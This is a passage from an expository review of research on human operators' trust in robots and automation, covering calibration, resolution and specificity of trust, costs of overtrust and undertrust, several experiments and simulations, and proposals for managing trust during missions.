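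Researchers can also try to change operators' trust by telling them more about the automation, without changing its reliability. In a 2021 experiment on finding underwater mines, *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, participants who learned how often the detection system raised false alarms trusted it more than those who did not. Their readiness to report a mine was also about the same whether the system gave few false alarms or many, while the readiness of uninformed participants varied with the system. Information about a fault raised trust here, whereas Clare's complaints about the scheduler lowered it slightly, if at all, perhaps because a known error rate is easier to allow for. Knowing the rate is also useful apart from its effect on trust, so this experiment does not isolate trust either.

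An experiment can change how automation presents itself while keeping its competence the same. In a 2024 study, *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, 32 people guided several aircraft past enemy fire to a landing strip, a task close to supervising robots. A software agent gave them route advice, and its rank and human-likeness varied. But the researchers inferred trust from whether people accepted the advice, so the study can show that an agent's presentation changes dependence, but not that it does so through trust.

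*Remotely seeing is believing* examines how people's trust in computer-controlled machines changes as they watch live or recorded video of the machines. Watching is a large part of a supervisor's job, and video could change a supervisor's trust without changing the machine. But to connect that trust with performance, viewers would also have to supervise the machine and decide when to step in.

*It's not what you think* (2023) comes closest to Clare's approach. It uses priming to change what people believe about a robot they drive remotely, aiming to improve their driving without altering the robot or its controls. Because these operators are already driving and have no automated planner to hand control to, the study tests whether beliefs about a robot change how people handle it, rather than whether trust changes how often they take over.

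## Why trust should match what the robots can do

The passages that Clare gave his operators changed how much they trusted the scheduler, though the scheduler itself stayed the same. Praise could bring one operator's trust closer to what the scheduler could do and move another's further from it. Many researchers therefore argue that designers should match operators' trust to the robots' abilities rather than raise it as far as possible.

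### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe the match with three properties. One is calibration, which is how closely a person's trust corresponds to the automation's capabilities. An operator overtrusts a planner when her trust exceeds what it can do, and undertrusts it when her trust falls short, which Lee and See call "distrust."

Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of ability. Suppose the planner chooses good routes 95% of the time in clear air and 55% of the time in smoke, while the operator's trust, on a 100-point scale, drops only from 78 to 72. Her resolution is poor, because a 40-point fall in ability lowered her trust by only six points. She undertrusts the planner in clear air and overtrusts it in smoke, but a researcher who compared only the averages would call her perfectly calibrated, because her trust and the planner's success rate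 both average 75.

Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. When functional specificity is high, an operator may trust robot 4 to find its way but not to recognise a victim. When it is low, she has one level of trust for the whole system. Temporal specificity is high when her trust follows the robots' ability from moment to moment, and low when it reflects only their long-term record.

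An operator with little time needs specificity, meaning a separate level of trust for each robot, to decide where to look. In a hypothetical example, six robots each propose ten routes. Three robots are right 95% of the time, and the other three have dirty cameras and are right 55% of the time, so 15 of the 60 routes are bad. The operator has time to check 30 routes and can fix any bad one she checks. If she trusts every robot at 75%, their average accuracy, and spreads her checks evenly, she catches 7.5 bad routes on average. If she knows which three robots are weak and checks only their routes, she catches 13.5.

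People seem to differ in resolution. Lee and See cite studies in which some people's trust changed substantially with the automation's capability, while other people's changed relatively little. In a 1993 experiment they describe, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with a high tendency detected 53.4% of its failures, and those with a low tendency detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the system in front of them, though they say this needs more study. A trusting person therefore doesn't necessarily overtrust a given robot.

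### What a mismatch costs

An operator who trusts a robot too much watches it too little to notice its mistakes, and steps in too rarely or too late. An operator who trusts it too little takes over when it would have managed alone, which wastes her time and keeps the other robots waiting. Experience doesn't necessarily correct either mistake. If a robot wrongly reports that a room is empty and the operator believes it, she may never learn that there was a victim inside. If she takes over a stuck robot that was about to free itself, she never sees it succeed.

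Freedy, De Visser and colleagues (2007) observed something like the second case in *Mixed Initiative Team Performance Assessment System (MITPAS) For Training and Operation*. Twelve young adults each controlled a simulated unmanned ground vehicle that had to eliminate six attackers along a route. The vehicle could aim and fire by itself, and the researchers set its firing competence to low, medium or high. Operators could improve its accuracy by driving it closer to the target. After about an hour and a half of training, including training in how to recognise the vehicle's typical failures, they did five missions at each level.

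Operators learned to work with the worst vehicle over the five trials. Their missions became shorter, and their reported workload fell to about the level of the other conditions. They hardly improved with the medium vehicle. Freedy and colleagues suggest that people adjust better to a robot with distinct behaviour than to one whose behaviour is hard to classify. If so, a robot that fails half the time may be harder to trust appropriately than one that nearly always fails.

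Operators who started with the worst vehicle also drove the better ones by hand over longer distances than operators who started with the best one (F(1,10) = 8.68, p < 0.05). Freedy and colleagues conclude that early experience of a poor robot made operators insensitive to later improvements, which Lee and See would call poor resolution. But if the researchers split the operators evenly, only four started with each vehicle. Those who started with the worst one had also practised driving closer from the beginning, so they may have kept doing it out of habit.

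### Measuring the mismatch

The most direct measure is calibration error, the difference between a person's trust and the automation's ability. Both must be on the same scale, but trust ratings have no natural conversion to percentages. If an operator rates a planner 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the planner is right 70% of the time, dividing 5 by 7 gives 71%, which is very slight overtrust. Measuring how far 5 lies along the scale from 1 to 7 gives 67%, which is slight undertrust. Researchers could avoid the conversion by asking the operator how often she expects the planner to be right, but that measures her belief about its reliability, not her trust.

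The measure also needs a single figure for ability, although a robot's ability may change from room to room. Researchers commonly ignore the sign of the difference, so overtrust and undertrust of the same size get the same score.

Another approach measures trust by what operators do. In *Measurement of trust in human-robot collaboration*, Freedy, DeVisser and colleagues (2007) based a measure of trust on decision analysis, which judges choices by their expected gains and losses. Their operators could override the vehicle, but had instructions to do so only when they thought it would shorten the mission.

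As a simplified, invented example of such a score, suppose a robot is trying to get through a half-blocked doorway. Each attempt takes 10 seconds and succeeds with probability p, so the robot needs 10/p seconds on average. The operator needs 25 seconds to drive it through by hand. She should therefore leave the robot alone if p is above 0.4 and take over if it is below.

| Robot's chance of success per attempt | Average time if left alone | Time if driven by hand | Cost of the wrong choice |
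|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11.1 s | 25 s | 13.9 s lost by taking over |
| 40% | 25 s | 25 s | none |
| 30% | 33.3 s | 25 s | 8.3 s lost by leaving it alone |

Adding up the seconds an operator loses gives a score in the mission's own units and separates needless overrides from missed ones. This score can differ sharply from calibration error, because an operator who misjudges the robot loses time only if the misjudgment changes what she does. An operator who thinks the robot succeeds 50% of the time, when the true rate is 90%, is off by 40 points but loses nothing, because she still leaves it alone. An operator who thinks it succeeds 45% of the time, when the true rate is 30%, is off by only 15 points but loses 8.3 seconds at every door.

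This kind of score depends on three assumptions. The researcher must know how the robot and the operator would each have done, including in the cases that did not happen. The operator must share the researcher's goal, which the instruction about mission time was presumably meant to ensure, and she must be free to act on her opinion. Even then, the score measures appropriate dependence, not trust, because she may override the robot out of high self-confidence.

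### Highest trust, worst results

*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* gives a clear example of high trust accompanying bad results. It compares five scenarios, each run 50 times with five simulated people and five simulated robots working for about 33 simulated hours. Trust and reliability are both scored from 0 to 100.

| Scenario | Robot reliability | Starting trust | Final trust | Tasks done successfully | Reported calibration error | Final trust minus reliability |
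|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust recovery | 90 | 20 | 38.2 | 63.8% | 52.1 | −51.8 |
| Optimal | 82 | 50 | 62.6 | 57.0% | 19.5 | −19.4 |
| High workload | 70 | 50 | 61.4 | 50.9% | 8.9 | −8.6 |
| Baseline | 70 | 50 | 58.6 | 50.8% | 11.5 | −11.4 |
| Unreliable robot | 40 | 70 | 73.2 | 33.4% | 33.2 | +33.2 |

The last column is the difference between final trust and the reliability that the programmer set. It nearly matches the reported calibration error, so that error seems to be little more than this difference.

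The team with the most trust did worst and the team with the least trust did best because the programmer of the scenarios gave the least reliable robots to the people who started with the most trust, and the most reliable robots to those who started with the least. Final trust follows the order of starting trust, and task success follows the order of reliability. When only reliability varied, trust rose with it (a correlation of 0.59).

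Trust in the unreliable robots still rose slightly, from 70 to 73, although they failed more often than they succeeded and the rules made each failure lower trust more than each success raised it. Something else in the rules must have increased trust, probably the robots' status messages, because in this model more frequent communication raises trust while making almost no difference to task success. Since the increase follows from the model's rules, an experiment would be needed to find out whether real operators would tolerate such robots for 33 hours.

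The simulation also supports calibration less well than the paper suggests. The paper advises designers to aim for good calibration over high trust, yet the most miscalibrated team in the table completed the most tasks. The "optimal" team came out ahead only on a composite index (0.714 against 0.700), which the paper attributes to better calibration. But the index itself rewards calibration, so it cannot show that calibration improves results. Undertrust did little harm in this model because the robots' reliability largely determined success, regardless of how much people trusted them.

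Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) came to a similar conclusion about high trust in work on robots that take a person's trust into account when planning their own actions. A robot that sought maximum trust did not maximise the team's results. For example, a rescue robot that searched the easy rooms first could build up a perfect record, and the operator might stop watching. She would then be looking elsewhere when it reached a staircase that it can climb only three times in ten. If the robot tried the staircase early, it would earn less trust, but the operator would know to help.

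Clare's experiment adds some evidence from human operators, since praise raised their trust but did not increase their coverage of the map. In the override example, less trust also gave better results with the worst planner.

### One unreliable drone among four

Most research on trust calibration concerns one person and one machine. When an operator supervises several robots, the failures of one may lower her trust in the rest. Researchers call this the pull-down effect, and before 2024 they had studied it only in laboratory tasks.

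*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) reports an experiment by Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and four colleagues, in which thirteen active and retired fighter pilots flew six scenarios in an immersive cockpit simulator. In each scenario, the pilots monitored four drones, reported any odd behaviour and chose one drone to strike a ground target. In four of the scenarios, one drone made errors, and in the other two all the drones worked perfectly.

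The unreliable drone did not significantly lower pilots' trust in the other drones. Lyons and colleagues also tested whether giving some drones different names and suggesting that they had different capabilities would help pilots tell them apart, but this made no significant difference. The pilots seemed to judge each drone separately either way, which Lee and See call high functional specificity.

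The unreliable drone increased the pilots' workload, and pilots reported less workload for drones they trusted more. This correlation is consistent with trust freeing an operator's attention, but it would appear even without that effect, because an unreliable drone both lowers trust and creates work.

Thirteen people are too few to rule out the pull-down effect. In a simple comparison of each pilot's trust with and without a bad drone nearby, the researchers would have had an 80% chance of detecting a drop only if it was about 0.85 standard deviations or larger, which is a large effect. Lyons said the study was small and needed replication. The task may also have encouraged pilots to tell the drones apart, because they had to watch each one for errors and report them. An operator who notices only that some robot has gone missing has less reason to limit her doubts to one robot.

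An operator is sometimes right to trust the other robots less after one fails. If robot 4 stops because its planner mistakes glass doors for open doorways, and all six robots run the same planner, the operator should trust all of them less near glass. She should still trust their victim detectors as much as before. If robot 4 stops because its wheel is jammed, its failure is no evidence about the other five. Good specificity therefore depends on knowing why a robot failed as well as which one failed. A record of failures covers only performance, the first of Lee and See's three bases of trust. The operator also needs some idea of how the planner works to know where the next failure is likely.

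### Trust that is good enough for the task

Webb and Hunt (2026) think that trust also has to fit the task. In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, they propose keeping trust at a "good enough" level for what the team is doing, which they call satisficing. That level changes during a mission. An operator may trust a robot enough to let it map an empty building but not enough to let it move among injured people.

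When trust falls short of what the task requires, their scheme allows two responses. The team can raise the operator's trust, for instance by having the robot explain what it did, or lower the trust required by giving the operator more control over the robot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the operator's trust in a robot is 60. Letting it map an empty corridor on its own requires 40, so the robot can carry on. Letting it move past a casualty on its own requires 80. If the robot instead proposes each move and waits for her approval, the requirement falls to 50, and the team can continue without raising her trust.

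Webb and Hunt want teams to write down the rules for such changes before the mission, including who is responsible for what and when a robot must hand back control. An unreliable drone near civilians would have to drop to a lower level of autonomy, while a slow rover in an empty building could keep full autonomy. The operators would also rate their trust beforehand and learn how the robots make decisions and where they tend to fail. Afterwards, the team would use the logs to assess whether a different response would have worked better.

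The proposal fits the doorway example, where the operator needed only to know whether the robot's chance of success was above or below 40%. But a minimum level does not protect against overtrust. An operator whose trust is 95 meets every requirement, even for a robot that deserves 50. Webb and Hunt allow for this by adding actions to dampen trust, such as a warning that a task may be beyond a robot's abilities. Their scheme therefore still needs calibration to keep trust from rising too high, which requires an estimate of what the robot can do.

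Estimating trust during a mission is harder. Webb and Hunt rule out pop-up questions because real operators in danger would not welcome them. They propose using indirect signs, including how often the operator overrides a robot, how close she stays to it, where she looks and how her heart rate changes. A program would combine these signs into a probability that she trusts each robot. In an earlier experiment with 22 participants who each worked with two robots, Webb, Hunt and colleagues found that changes in rated trust correlated with how closely participants' movements synchronised with those of the robot they used most.

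An override is an ambiguous sign of distrust, both here and in a score based on overrides. If the operator takes over robot 4 only because she can see a blocked door that it cannot, the robot might start explaining itself even though she has no complaint. Synchronised movement avoids this problem but does not help a supervisor at a desk. Webb and Hunt also cite a review of apologies, denials, explanations and promises from robots that have made mistakes. The review found mixed results and no single best method.

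Handing back control can also fail if the operator has no attention to spare. If smoke fills the building, trust in all six robots may fall below the required level at once. If each robot then asks for help and each request takes 30 seconds, the last robot waits two and a half minutes. A scheme designed for one person supervising two robots may therefore need different rules when there are twenty, perhaps having robots stop safely instead of asking for help. Webb and Hunt present their scheme as an outline and report no test of it as a whole.

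### If trust barely predicts what operators do

This argument assumes that operators act on their trust, but people's trust ratings correlate only weakly with how much they depend on automation. An operator could have well-calibrated trust with good resolution and still leave a failing robot alone too long.

Operators should not depend on automation in proportion to their trust in it. If the planner is right 70% of the time, an operator who is less accurate and cannot tell its good routes from its bad ones should accept all of its routes, not 70% of them. Besides trust that matches the planner's ability, she needs an accurate idea of how well she would do herself, which the novices in the tunnel experiment seemed to lack.

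Johnson and Bradshaw, who study teamwork between people and machines, would rather support appropriate reliance (called dependence here) than aim at trust. A designer who followed this advice would ask what the operator needs to step in at the right moment. The operator might need the map to mark routes to which the planner assigns low confidence, or a way to redirect a robot with one click instead of driving it. Both could improve her interventions even if her trust didn't change. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) has a partly similar aim. It explores ways to calibrate how fighter pilots divide their attention between watching an autopilot and doing other tasks, but also ways to affect their trust in it.

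Defenders of calibration can answer that the disagreement is mostly about means, since Lee and See's review is subtitled "Designing for appropriate reliance". Lee and See think trust matters most when automation is too complex to understand fully and when no procedure covers the situation. A better map can help the operator in situations the designers anticipated. When a robot does something nobody foresaw, she has to decide whether to leave it alone based on her general opinion of it, so it helps if that opinion is accurate.

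They can also point out that the weak correlation comes mostly from comparing different people, while calibration concerns how one person's trust changes with what her robots can do. And if trust affects where an operator looks more than when she intervenes, good calibration would first affect which robots she watches.

An experiment could compare the two approaches by giving one group of operators a map that marks the routes where the planner's confidence is low. Another group would be trained to match their trust ratings to the planner's record, without any information about particular routes. If the map improved the timing of operators' interventions and the training did not, designers would have good reason to follow Johnson and Bradshaw. If the training helped mainly when the planner failed in ways the map did not mark, that would be fairly strong evidence for Lee and See's account.
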